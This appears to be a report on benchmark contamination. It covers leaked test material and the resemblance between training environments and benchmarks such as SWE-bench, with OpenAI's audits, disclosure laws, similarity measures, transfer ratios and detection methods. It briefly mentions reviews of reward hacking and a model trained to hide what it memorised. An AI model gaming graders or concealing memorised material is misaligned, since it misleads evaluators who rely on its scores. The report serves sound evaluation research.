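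Google spreads its information over several documents. Its *Model cards* page lists many cards, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October 2026. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) includes reinforcement learning data among the kinds of data used after initial training. That category could cover anything from arithmetic problems to a full simulation of an office. The *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card gives benchmark results and refers readers to a separate page for the methods.

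The published statements bear on three different matters:

| Matter | What the developer has disclosed | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | Exact-match, 20-gram and canary filters; AIME material survived them | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Text overlap | Data cleaning in general terms; possible overlap with a mathematics test, unchecked | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Memorisation | A score from 0 to 1 for each SWE-bench patch | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview |
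| Training environments | Practice on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Training environments | Reviews of reward hacking, lying and grader awareness | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Training environments | Which alignment tests came after training | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
| Training environments | Reinforcement learning data as a category | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro |

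A gap in this record is not evidence that a developer aimed its training at a benchmark. Anthropic may well have run the Opus 4.5 filters again for Fable 5.1 without describing them. A company that copied a benchmark's design could publish the same few lines about data cleaning as one that carefully avoided doing so. Even a long account of text filters doesn't show that a developer avoided training on similar tasks.

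### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Outsiders can still test for leaks, to a limited extent, by questioning the finished models. OpenAI did this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug fixes that it had helped make a standard. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over the preceding six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting further gains. It published the results in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

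OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that required a particular detail of the solution that the task did not mention. In one case the tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that were not in the description.

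The 59.4% applies to a selection of hard tasks, not the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If a model could not pass any of those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that.

Some models had nevertheless passed tasks of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software project had introduced the parameter around that time.

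To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A further model judged how much specific information each answer revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions. All three models, from three companies, could reproduce material from some of the tasks:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced the official fix for one bug after seeing a short piece of the description.
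- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method involved in another and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix, including line numbers, when it had only the task's identification number.

Anthropic had described the text filters for Opus 4.5 three months earlier. The filters may have worked as intended. SWE-bench takes its bugs from popular open-source projects, and many developers train on those projects' code, so a model can learn a fix from the project's own files without seeing a copy of the benchmark. Still, Opus 4.5 had seen some of the answers, and a reader could have wrongly concluded from the decontamination section that it had seen none.

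OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much a model had seen of the benchmark's own problems and solutions in training. It did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall, so the audit does not show how many percentage points the leaks added to scores. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks and no model had recited a complete fix.

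### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The recommendation did not last. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined these tasks too, and reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks for closer inspection. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 249.

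Some of the faults were familiar, such as tests that required unstated details. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which made the tasks too easy. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so by their count a model with that pass rate must have passed at least 105 broken ones. They gave weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault was something else, such as a hidden requirement or a misleading prompt.

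The model may have done this by guessing well from the surrounding code or by remembering something about the project. It may also have been trained on thousands of tasks graded by tests from similar projects, and so have learned what such tests tend to check. This last explanation is speculative, but that skill would raise a benchmark score far more than it would help a customer.

### Why the audits cannot measure practice

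Both audits examined the benchmarks, and the earlier one also examined what the models could recall, but neither examined the tasks the models had been trained on. OpenAI's 15-turn interrogation can show that a model recalls the official fix for a particular bug. A model trained on other bugs could not recall that fix, so it would pass the interrogation even if its training on those bugs accounted for most of its score.

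The same 731 tasks were there at the beginning and end of the eight months, so broken tasks alone cannot explain a rise of 57 points, and something about the models must have changed. Leaks seem to have been less of a problem on SWE-bench Pro than on its predecessor, so the most likely explanations are better programming ability and more practice at this kind of task. Both probably contributed, but the audit doesn't show how much each did.

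To do that, OpenAI would have to know what each model had been trained on and when. It presumably has records of this for its own models, but not for its competitors'.

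## Who has asked developers to disclose more, and does any law require it?

Researchers have asked developers to report how much test material appears in their training data, and a transparency index now scores companies on whether they do. Nobody appears to have published a complete proposal for reporting how closely training environments resemble tests, and no law requires developers to report this. Such a report would probably build on the existing requests and laws, which also show how developers respond when asked.

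### A figure to go with every score

The most developed request comes from *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. It argues that any developer that publishes results on a public test should release its training data, publish figures on how much that data overlaps with the test, or both.

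The need for disclosure is fairly new. In older machine-learning research, the person who designed a test usually also supplied the training set and could keep the two separate. Today a developer assembles its own training data and often keeps it private, while someone else writes the test and often publishes it. When the training data is private, only the developer can check it for test material. That material can get in when the developer collects text from the web, or when the test's designer took the questions from public text such as Wikipedia. Evaluators can also leak a test by running it, if the developer stores the questions they send to its model and later trains on them.

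Zhang and colleagues compare overlap figures to confidence intervals, which statisticians are expected to publish with their results. A score of 80% on a coding test is hard to interpret if the model may have seen half the answers, just as a poll is hard to interpret without its margin of error. An overlap figure would have given readers reason from the start to question the strong results OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on problems from the programming site Codeforces. OpenAI said there was no contamination, but outsiders later found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

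The comparison is a good one, but a margin of error is in the same units as the result, whereas a reader can't tell from an overlap of 9% how many points to subtract. When questions have leaked, a developer can avoid this problem by dropping them and scoring the rest again, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 and Alibaba did for its model Qwen2. That would not work for practice on similar tasks, because every task in the benchmark may resemble the training, leaving nothing to score.

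### Nine models out of 30

To find out how many developers already disclosed enough, Zhang and colleagues examined one leading model from each of 30 developers, counting only models with results from before September 2024. A model scored 1 if its training data was public, since anyone could then measure the overlap. It also scored 1 if the developer reported overlap on the public tests it had used, in meaningful detail and with a clear account of the method. All other models scored 0. The researchers did not judge whether the method was good.

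Nine models scored 1. Four had open training data, and the other five came from OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer, a company that makes models for businesses. Of the 21 models that scored 0, 20 had no analysis, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had one with too little detail about the method.

Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted their developers. Writer ran a script that the researchers supplied and found some overlap on 13 of 27 test sets. Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report, and Apple specified which tests it had filtered out of its training data. The researchers made the same request about the other 21, but none of those qualified.

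The standard was also fairly low. OpenAI's analysis covered six of the eight public tests on which it had reported GPT-4's results, and Alibaba's covered eight of 14. The companies matched text in different ways, so their figures are not comparable. The standard also treated filtering the training data as an implicit report of zero overlap. By that rule, Anthropic might well have earned a 1 for its Claude Opus 4.5 filters, although AIME questions and answers got through them.

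Zhang and colleagues had also tried to get developers to measure overlap in the same way. Under their protocol, a developer would run a public script over its private training data to get an overlap score for each test question. The developer would send only the scores to an outside group, which would combine them into a figure for each test and publish it. Almost all the developers involved were willing to share scores for individual questions if they didn't have to identify the questions, and one was willing to share the matching text.

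Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the protocol never spread widely. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of incentives. The protocol kept training data private, so concern about confidentiality alone probably doesn't explain why it didn't spread. A company that reports a high overlap gives people reason to doubt its score, and its competitors can avoid that doubt by reporting nothing.

### A newer count

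Several of the same researchers work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) added a question on train-test overlap. It assessed the leading models of 13 companies as of May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. None of the companies earned the point, not even IBM, whose total of 95 was the highest in the index's history.

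The fall from nine to zero is partly because the four developers with open training data were not among the 13 companies, and partly because the standard was higher. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's score sheet for o3, states that a developer must report overlap "with every capability evaluation" for which it publishes results, and describe its method. OpenAI's analysis of GPT-4 would have failed under this rule because it left out two tests. For o3, OpenAI disclosed nothing about overlap.

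Cooperation with the index has declined more generally. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell by 17 points in a year, to 41 out of 100. Stricter questions may explain some of that drop, but they can't directly explain why the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

Zhang and colleagues would let each developer choose which tests to report, so the figures might be of limited use for trend lines even if every developer complied. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) catalogued 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. An overlap figure for a test that appears in only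 one release may help a reader interpret that score, but there is no trend to correct. A forecaster would want overlap figures for the same few tests, from every developer and for every model in the trend.

### Could better tests make disclosure unnecessary?

If developers won't disclose more, evaluators could try to do without the extra information. Zhang and colleagues discuss several ways to do this, which they consider useful supplements to disclosure but not replacements for it.

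Evaluators can look for leaked test questions using only a model's responses. Some methods give the model the beginning of a question and check whether it can complete it. Others check how much probability the model assigns to a question's unusual words, or whether it assigns more probability to the questions in their published order. These methods depend on assumptions about how often the material appeared in training and how the developer trained the model. A developer could also train a model not to reveal what it had memorised.

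Private tests are less likely to leak, but the public has to trust the organisation that holds them, unless that organisation shares them with a reliable third party. New tests work until developers train the next models on more recent data. Evaluators can keep adding fresh questions, but this costs money, and later models then face different questions, which makes progress over several years hard to interpret. Canary strings help only where test designers include them, which they do inconsistently.

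All these methods are aimed at leaked material, so none of them rules out practice on similar tasks.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* (2025) goes further and argues for evaluations in which no test example is too similar to any training example. This would address practice on similar tasks as well as leaks, and evaluators would have much less need for disclosure if they could guarantee it. But guaranteeing it requires knowing what the training examples were. Competition organisers can rule out copies by writing new tasks after a developer has finished training, but they can't tell from outside how similar those tasks are to the ones used in training. For agents, this approach would probably need some of the information that disclosure would provide.

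It would also be a poor fit for tests of everyday work such as bug fixing, which developers have good reason to train for. If evaluators excluded everything similar, they could be testing something few customers want.

### From shared text to similar tasks

Zhang and colleagues' argument concerns copied text, but one remark extends it towards training environments. They ultimately want to measure how well a model generalises, and they note that this could "extend to train-test overlap at the task or domain level". A developer could then report that it had trained a model to fix bugs in Python projects, even if none of those bugs came from the test.

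One of their examples shows that even a text match can reveal this kind of similarity. The phrase "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list" is typical of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. A model with this phrase in its training data has probably trained on LSAT questions or similar ones, even if it never saw the question on the test. Zhang and colleagues prefer the word "overlap" to "contamination" partly because overlap isn't necessarily bad and can help readers understand a result.

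The paper doesn't develop the remark into a proposal, define overlap between tasks, or specify how to report it. It also points out that models go through several stages of training with different data, and that developers may not keep good internal records of what they used. A developer asked about its environments might therefore have to improve its records first.

The transparency index comes a little closer to covering practice. Wan and colleagues gave developers a point for listing the capabilities they specifically optimised during *post-training* (the training, including reinforcement learning, that a model gets after it has learned to predict text). Seven of the 13 companies earned it. OpenAI submitted a passage from its launch announcement that praised o3's abilities in coding, mathematics, science and visual tasks, but it got no point because the passage did not identify which abilities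 OpenAI had trained for.

That is a sensible distinction, but the list can be very short. The index's own example of a good answer lists only coding, retrieving information, languages other than English, and tool use. A developer could write "coding" whether it had trained on a broad mixture of programming work or built 100,000 imitations of SWE-bench tasks. The list also doesn't have to include dates or amounts of training. None of the index's 100 questions mentions training environments by name.

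Zhang and colleagues ask developers to disclose overlap with test data, Wan and colleagues ask them to disclose overlap and a list of trained capabilities, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard* calls for tests that don't resemble the training data. No researcher, forecaster, evaluator or legislator appears to have specified which environments developers should report, which tests to compare them with, and what measure of similarity to use.

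### Developers that already describe their environments

Some developers voluntarily publish part of this information. *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), a technical report, states that its team trained the model on 147 environments containing 2,201,439 tasks, and breaks the environments down by sector. The team built most of them itself, mainly for quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning. It also built long software tasks in which the model has to recreate a popular open-source project in another programming language. Readers can at least use this information to see which benchmarks to examine more closely.

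The report also shows why a list of environments is not enough to estimate exposure. The team's training software chose tasks according to how much the model was learning from them, and the model trained on only 30,509 different tasks, about 1.4% of those available. Many of the environments were added late in training, as they became public. Counting the available tasks would greatly overestimate the variety of tasks the model trained on, and two models given the same list of environments could have trained on quite different tasks.

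*INTELLECT-3* (2025), a technical report from Prime Intellect, describes the company's open collection, the Environments Hub, where each environment is a separate software package with its own version history. An outsider can download an environment and compare its prompts, tools and grader with those of a benchmark. The versions matter because a small change to a grader can change what a model learns. But to work out a particular model's exposure, a forecaster would also need to know which versions its developer used, when, and for how many attempts.

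A company that sells access to a closed model has more to lose from such openness than a team that wants others to use its environments. But these reports show that developers can count and categorize their environments, and that at least some can track versions.

### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to publish information about their models. None of these laws requires developers to compare their training environments with public tests.

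| Law | In force from | What developers must publish | Does it cover training environments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | 2 August 2025 | A summary of training content | Perhaps in part |
| California AB 2013 | 1 January 2026 | Summaries of training datasets | Perhaps in part |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | No specific duty |
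| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Safety frameworks | No specific duty |

The EU rule requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed public summary of the content used for the training", following an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Slides from the European AI Office, *Template for summary of training data* (2025), point out that a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, calls for a summary that is "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed".

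According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, to exercise their rights. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) also describes its purpose in terms of intellectual property and data protection. The summary is not mainly meant for forecasters, and a company could tell a novelist whether it trained on her books without giving a forecaster any useful information about whether it trained a model on 50,000 tasks that look like SWE-bench.

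It's also unclear how much of a training environment counts as "content". Epoch AI notes that suppliers often deliver an environment as a Docker container, a software package with everything a program needs to run. The prompts and office documents inside it look like content in the ordinary sense, but the tools and the grader are programs, and the model produces its own attempts during training.

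The template's categories could cover some of this. *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a page from the compliance company ISMS.online, lists AI feedback through reinforcement learning under synthetic data. That category might cover a grader that is a language model, but it fits less well for a grader that only runs a project's tests. A residual category includes datasets that a company has commissioned people to label, which might cover tasks bought from a specialist supplier. Even if these categories are read broadly, a company could describe the type of data it used without naming any benchmark that the data resembles.

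California's AB 2013 has a similar limitation. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post summaries of their training datasets on their websites, including the sources and types of data, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. Developers must also give the dates when they first used the datasets in development, which is more useful for trend lines. If a collection of training environments counts as a dataset, those dates could provide part of its provenance.

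Suppose a developer bought 5,000 bug-fixing environments in March and used them to train a model released in June. Under AB 2013, it might have to mention a dataset of programming tasks and the date it first used them. A forecaster could then see that the June model had been trained on new coding tasks, which would help. But the developer wouldn't have to reveal that the tasks used the same format and type of grader as SWE-bench Pro, and a high-level summary could combine them with a much larger collection of code.

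SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly about catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. A developer might mention its training environments when it explains a risk assessment, but neither law specifically requires this. Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026, as the publication Transformer reported that month in "The strongest AI bills yet". All three would set up evaluations of AI models, but the resulting scores would have the same problem unless the evaluators also learned what the models had practised.

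The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* distinguishes from the compulsory template. The code helps companies meet a separate duty under Article 53 to keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model. A description of the training process could reasonably include training environments, and may be a better place for them than a summary of content. However, companies have to give this documentation to regulators only on request, and don't have to publish it.

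## How can the similarity between a training environment and a test be measured?

*Environment similarity* is how closely a training environment matches a test in its material, format, tools, grader and skills, even if the two share no questions. There is no standard way to measure it. One approach is to compare the environment and the test part by part. Another is to train a model in the environment and measure how much its test score changes.

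Comparing the parts of two environments and measuring how much training on one helps with the other are both older than language-model agents. *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Visús, García and Fernández, 2021) surveyed both kinds of measure for reinforcement-learning problems. Researchers can compare the parts before doing any training, but the closest match may not help. Measuring the effect of training shows directly whether it helps, but requires running the experiment first. The survey concluded that probably no single measure suits every case, so developers would do better to report several.

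### Comparing the parts

The formal description of a reinforcement-learning problem lists the parts to compare. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives the usual five: states, actions, transitions, a reward and a distribution of starting states. In a coding environment, the state is everything on the simulated computer at a given moment, and an action is a command or an edit. The transitions determine what each action changes, the reward is the grader's score, and the starting distribution determines which broken repository the agent gets. An agent usually sees only some of the state, such as the file it has open, and what it sees is called an observation.

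For a bug-fixing benchmark, the comparison could look like this:

| Part | Formal counterpart | What a close match would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | Starting states | Bugs from the same software projects |
| Starting point | Starting states | A repository with a few failing tests |
| Prompt format | Observations | Bug reports with the same layout and level of detail |
| Actions and tools | Actions | The same code editor and command line |
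| Response to actions | Transitions | The same error messages and time limits |
| Grader | Reward | Hidden tests, all of which must pass |
| Task length | Transitions, including the rule for ending an attempt | Bugs that take a person about as long to fix |
| Skill | None | Finding a fault in unfamiliar code |

The formal description covers the problem but not what an agent must know to solve it, so somebody has to judge the skill required.

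Small settings can matter a great deal. In Atari games where the player has several lives, two popular software packages end the attempt by default when the player loses one, and two others let it continue. Castro shows that this setting can have a large effect on an algorithm's measured performance. A developer that reported only "trained on Atari games" or "trained on bug fixing" would therefore leave out important details.

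Publishing the comparison for each part seems better than combining the rows into one similarity score, because the weights would be arbitrary. An environment could match the benchmark on seven parts out of eight and still train a model to do something quite different because its grader differs.

### Text overlap, embeddings and model judges

A developer with thousands of environments can't compare them all with tests by hand. Of the automatic methods, searching for shared text, as Anthropic's 20-gram rule does, takes the least compute, but it misses most rewritten material.

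Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for *semantic duplicates* of test questions, which are differently worded training examples that teach a model enough to solve the question. They then applied published decontamination methods to these duplicates to see how many the methods would remove. For CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, the best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, all the methods together removed only 0.6%.

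*Embeddings* can find many of these. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are the same. In Spiesberger and colleagues' samples, 60–85% of the pairs with a cosine above 0.8 were real duplicates. The rate was near zero among the least similar pairs they checked.

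But closeness in topic doesn't reliably predict how much a model will gain from training. *EnvScaler* (2026) used embeddings to rank its synthetic training environments by how closely their topics and tool descriptions matched those of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. A small model trained on the most similar half did about as well as one trained on the least similar half, and both did much better than the untrained model. This was supervised training on a stronger model's attempts. One automated process also generated all the environments, so even the least similar half may have had a lot in common with the benchmark.

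Similarity can also be measured by comparing program code. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared 1,000 synthetic environments with one another to check that they differed, using the structure of their functions and the names in their code. It found no structural duplicates at its chosen threshold. The same method could compare an environment's tools and grader with a benchmark's. The method would miss similarities between programs that do the same job in different ways.

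A language model can also judge whether two problems are duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this by comparing a model's answers with their own labels for 190 items. The model identified at least 96% of the exact or equivalent pairs, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem was a subset of the other, and wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. Because duplicates are rare, even a 5.5% error rate would produce many false positives, 55,000 in a million unrelated pairs.

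In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) compared environments by what the agent does in them instead of what the tasks look like. They listed 82 behaviours, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating the action that failed, and had a judge count them in each attempt. These counts gave every environment a profile. They then trained an agent in an online shop and checked whether its scores rose most in the environments whose profiles were most like the shop's.

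Similarity predicted improvement to a fair extent. In the three environments where the agent had not trained, the rank correlation between the two was 0.60. A more technical measure of similarity, which compares the changes that two environments would make to the model's weights, had a correlation of only 0.18. Grouping the 82 behaviours into 11 broad skills lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.43, partly because two environments can both involve "tool use" and require quite different things. This is a reason to distrust a disclosure that lists only broad skills.

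The result is promising but fragile. When the profiles included only desirable behaviours, the correlation was −0.52, so the measure would have predicted the wrong direction. The correlations also pool 19 checkpoints with only three unfamiliar environments, and successive checkpoints share most of their training.

### Two robots that look the same

Even a careful comparison of parts can mislead. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) studies two versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling. One is from OpenAI's Gym collection and the other is from DeepMind's Control Suite. They use the same physics simulator and have nearly the same goal.

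DeepMind's version differs from Gym's in three important ways. Its robot has an extra joint, its reward always lies between 0 and 1, and an attempt continues after the robot falls, whereas Gym ends it. The researchers ran three learning algorithms on both versions, with 30 random starting points each. On Gym's version, an algorithm called SAC solved the task, and two others, MBPO and ALM, did as well or better. On DeepMind's version, SAC performed poorly, and MBPO and ALM received no reward.

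The rule about falling was the most obvious possible cause, so the team removed it from Gym's version. SAC and ALM scored about the same as before, although MBPO did worse, so the rule explains at most part of the difference. A fourth algorithm, which learns skills without a reward, had learned various ways of moving on Gym's version in earlier work, but on DeepMind's it learned to hold different static poses.

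These experiments tested whether an algorithm could learn each task from scratch, not whether a robot trained on one version could hop on the other, and they involved no language models. But if a developer described both environments as "a one-legged robot that hops forward", readers would assume the two were interchangeable. Differences in a reward range or an ending rule may matter more than the robot, and they are easy to leave out of a disclosure.

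### Training in the environment and watching the score

To measure the effect directly, a developer can make several copies of one model, train each on different material and give them all the same benchmark. A *transfer ratio* compares the gain from the environment with the gain from the benchmark's own tasks:

transfer ratio = (score after the environment − baseline) / (score after the benchmark's own tasks − baseline)

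Here is an invented example. A model scores 40% on a bug-fixing benchmark before the extra training.

| Extra training (invented figures) | Score | Gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | – | – |
| The benchmark's own tasks | 60% | 20 points | 1.0 |
| The environment in question | 52% | 12 points | 0.6 |
| An unrelated control environment | 44% | 4 points | 0.2 |

Training on the environment provides 60% of the benefit of practising on the benchmark itself. The control is needed because almost any training may help a little, for instance by teaching the model to finish within the time limit. Here that general effect accounts for 4 of the 12 points, and the other 8 come from something the environment and the benchmark share.

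That could be a real skill. To find out, the developer needs a fresh test of the same skill in another format, perhaps with different tools and a person judging the fixes. If the environment-trained model also gains 10 points on this test, most of the improvement probably comes from general skill at fixing bugs. If it gains only 2, most of the improvement probably comes from practice for the benchmark. The ratio is 0.6 in both cases, so the developer should not report it without the fresh result.

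The fresh test must be able to show an improvement. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. It did not improve on a related test of detective puzzles. The training may have helped only with MuSR, or the puzzles may have been too hard for the model to show any gain. It scored only 28% on them, and guessing gives about 24%.

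For the denominator, the model should train on some of the benchmark's tasks and be tested on others, or else its score will include memorised answers. (The Oracle Performance Gap includes them on purpose.) On MBPP, training on exact copies of half the questions raised Olmo 3's score by 17 points on those questions and 9 points on the rest. An environment that raised the score by 6 points would have a ratio of 0.35 if the developer used 17 as the denominator, or 0.67 if it used 9.

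The ratio is also noisy. If the benchmark in the invented example had 500 tasks and the model attempted each one once, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 0.3 to 0.9, and variation between training runs would widen it.

### Transfer ratios from a real experiment

Xi and colleagues published results for their five environments in enough detail to calculate some ratios. They also recorded five yes-or-no properties of each environment, such as whether the agent sees a list of valid actions and whether it earns partial credit, so we can check whether training transfers better between environments with matching properties.

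| Training environment | Test environment | Matching properties | Ratio, smaller model | Ratio, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | Household chores | 5 of 5 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Search engine | Online shop | 3 of 5 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Online shop | Grid world | 2 of 5 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Grid world | Online shop | 2 of 5 | 0.18 | −0.32 |

In this selection of four cases, the pair that matched on all five properties showed almost no transfer, while training in the shop gave the highest ratios in the grid world, which it matched on only two. Five properties are a crude description, and a fuller comparison might predict transfer better. The grid-world ratios also make the transfer look larger than it was, because the models already scored over 60% there and training in the grid world itself added only 22 to 25 points.

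How much training in one environment helps in another also depends on which one is used for training. For the larger model, training in the shop improved performance in the grid world by over half as much as training in the grid world itself, but training in the grid world made the model much worse at shopping. Comparing the environments' parts can't capture this difference, because the result is the same whichever environment comes first.

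### Starting models, mixtures and cost

Training in the grid world made the smaller model better at shopping and the larger one worse, so a developer can't safely measure the ratio on a small, cheap model and apply it to a large one. Results can also differ between two versions of the same model. When Liu and colleagues trained two versions of their model on the Sokoban puzzle, the shopping score fell by 56% for one and by 11% for the other, which had already been trained on examples that included shopping.

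The starting model may also have already trained on thousands of similar bugs. Training on either the environment or the benchmark's own tasks would then add little, and the ratio, one small number divided by another, could take almost any value. The most informative starting point is probably a checkpoint from just before the developer introduced that type of environment, but only the developer is likely to have it.

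Training in one environment can also change the score in another. For Xi and colleagues' larger model, training in the crafting game alone raised the shopping score by 9.7 points, and training in the grid world alone lowered it by 18.3. Adding both effects to the baseline predicts a score of 20.0% after training in both. The actual score, with the crafting game first, was 23.0%, close to the prediction. But the order of training changed some of the study's other results by 10 points or more, and adding separate effects doesn't account for order.

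Testing every combination of environments is impractical. Avalon-M1's developers used 147 environments. Measuring each one separately, with three repeats, would take 441 training runs, and there are 10,731 possible pairs. Comparing text takes much less compute. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded 260 gigabytes of it in about two days on eight H100 chips. A sensible compromise would be to compare the parts of every environment automatically, sort the environments into families, and measure transfer only for the families that look most similar to an important benchmark. A developer could also leave out one family at a time from a smaller version of its full training mixture, which would capture some of the interactions between families.

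### How a developer could game the measure

If a high similarity figure makes people discount a benchmark score, developers will want a low figure, and they could get one without changing what the model learns.

Text overlap is the easiest similarity measure to reduce. A developer could have a model reword every prompt and rename the tools. The developer could also add irrelevant text, which would lower the proportion of the environment's text that it shares with a benchmark and might change its embedding. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text for a reason other than hiding similarity, and found that it usually had little effect on how much the agent improved in its training environment.

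An average over all environments is also easy to manipulate. *EnvScaler*'s automated process builds an environment for about $1, so a developer could lower the average by adding 1,000 unrelated environments for about $1,000 and barely using them. Weighting each environment by its number of training attempts would prevent this, as would reporting the most similar environments separately.

Transfer ratios are harder to fake, but a developer could still make choices that lower them. It could stop the training early, choose a starting model that learns little from the environment, or inflate the denominator by testing on the same tasks it trained on. It could also pick a control that helps a lot, which would make the environment's contribution look small. Publishing the procedure before running the experiment would rule out some of this. Honest developers would also have to make these choices,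 and could easily make them differently from one another.

### What outsiders could check

If an environment's files are public, outsiders can compare its parts, including its tools and grader, with those of a test. They can also train an open-weight model in the environment and calculate a transfer ratio, though the result may not hold for a closed model. Public training data allows more direct checks. Olmo 3's developers had filtered their data to remove test material, but Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in the model's reinforcement-learning data. The developers have since corrected the error.

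When a model is closed and its training environments are secret, outsiders can't train copies of it from an earlier checkpoint, but they can give it a new test and look for signs that test questions leaked into its training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for detecting such leaks with a statistical guarantee. It relies on the order of the questions in a benchmark's published file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than a random shuffle, while a model that has memorised the file may assign it a higher one.

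The researchers divided a benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions and compared the probability that the model gave each block in its original order with the average over shuffled versions. They then used a standard statistical test to check whether the difference was larger than chance would explain. To try the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on text that contained ten test sets, each repeated between 1 and 100 times. They detected every set that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further trials, they found that the threshold for detection was about four copies. When they applied the method to five public models, they found little evidence of widespread verbatim leaks.

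The method requires the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which many companies don't provide. The published order of the test questions also has to be arbitrary. The method detects only verbatim copies, not practice on similar tasks.

Reinforcement learning makes even test questions that leaked into training harder to detect. Most detectors look for text that a model finds more probable because it was trained on it in earlier stages, but reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, whatever their wording. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did little better than guessing at identifying mathematics and logic problems planted in this stage of training. The paper's method asks the model to solve a problem twice, the second time in a different way, and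 checks whether the model's pattern of uncertainty stays the same. With two 7-billion-weight models, it ranked a problem used in training above an unused one 70% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Later training can also make it harder to detect that a model has already seen test questions. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models that had learned test questions from worked examples, and every detector it tested became less accurate.

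## What would a forecaster need to know to correct a trend line?

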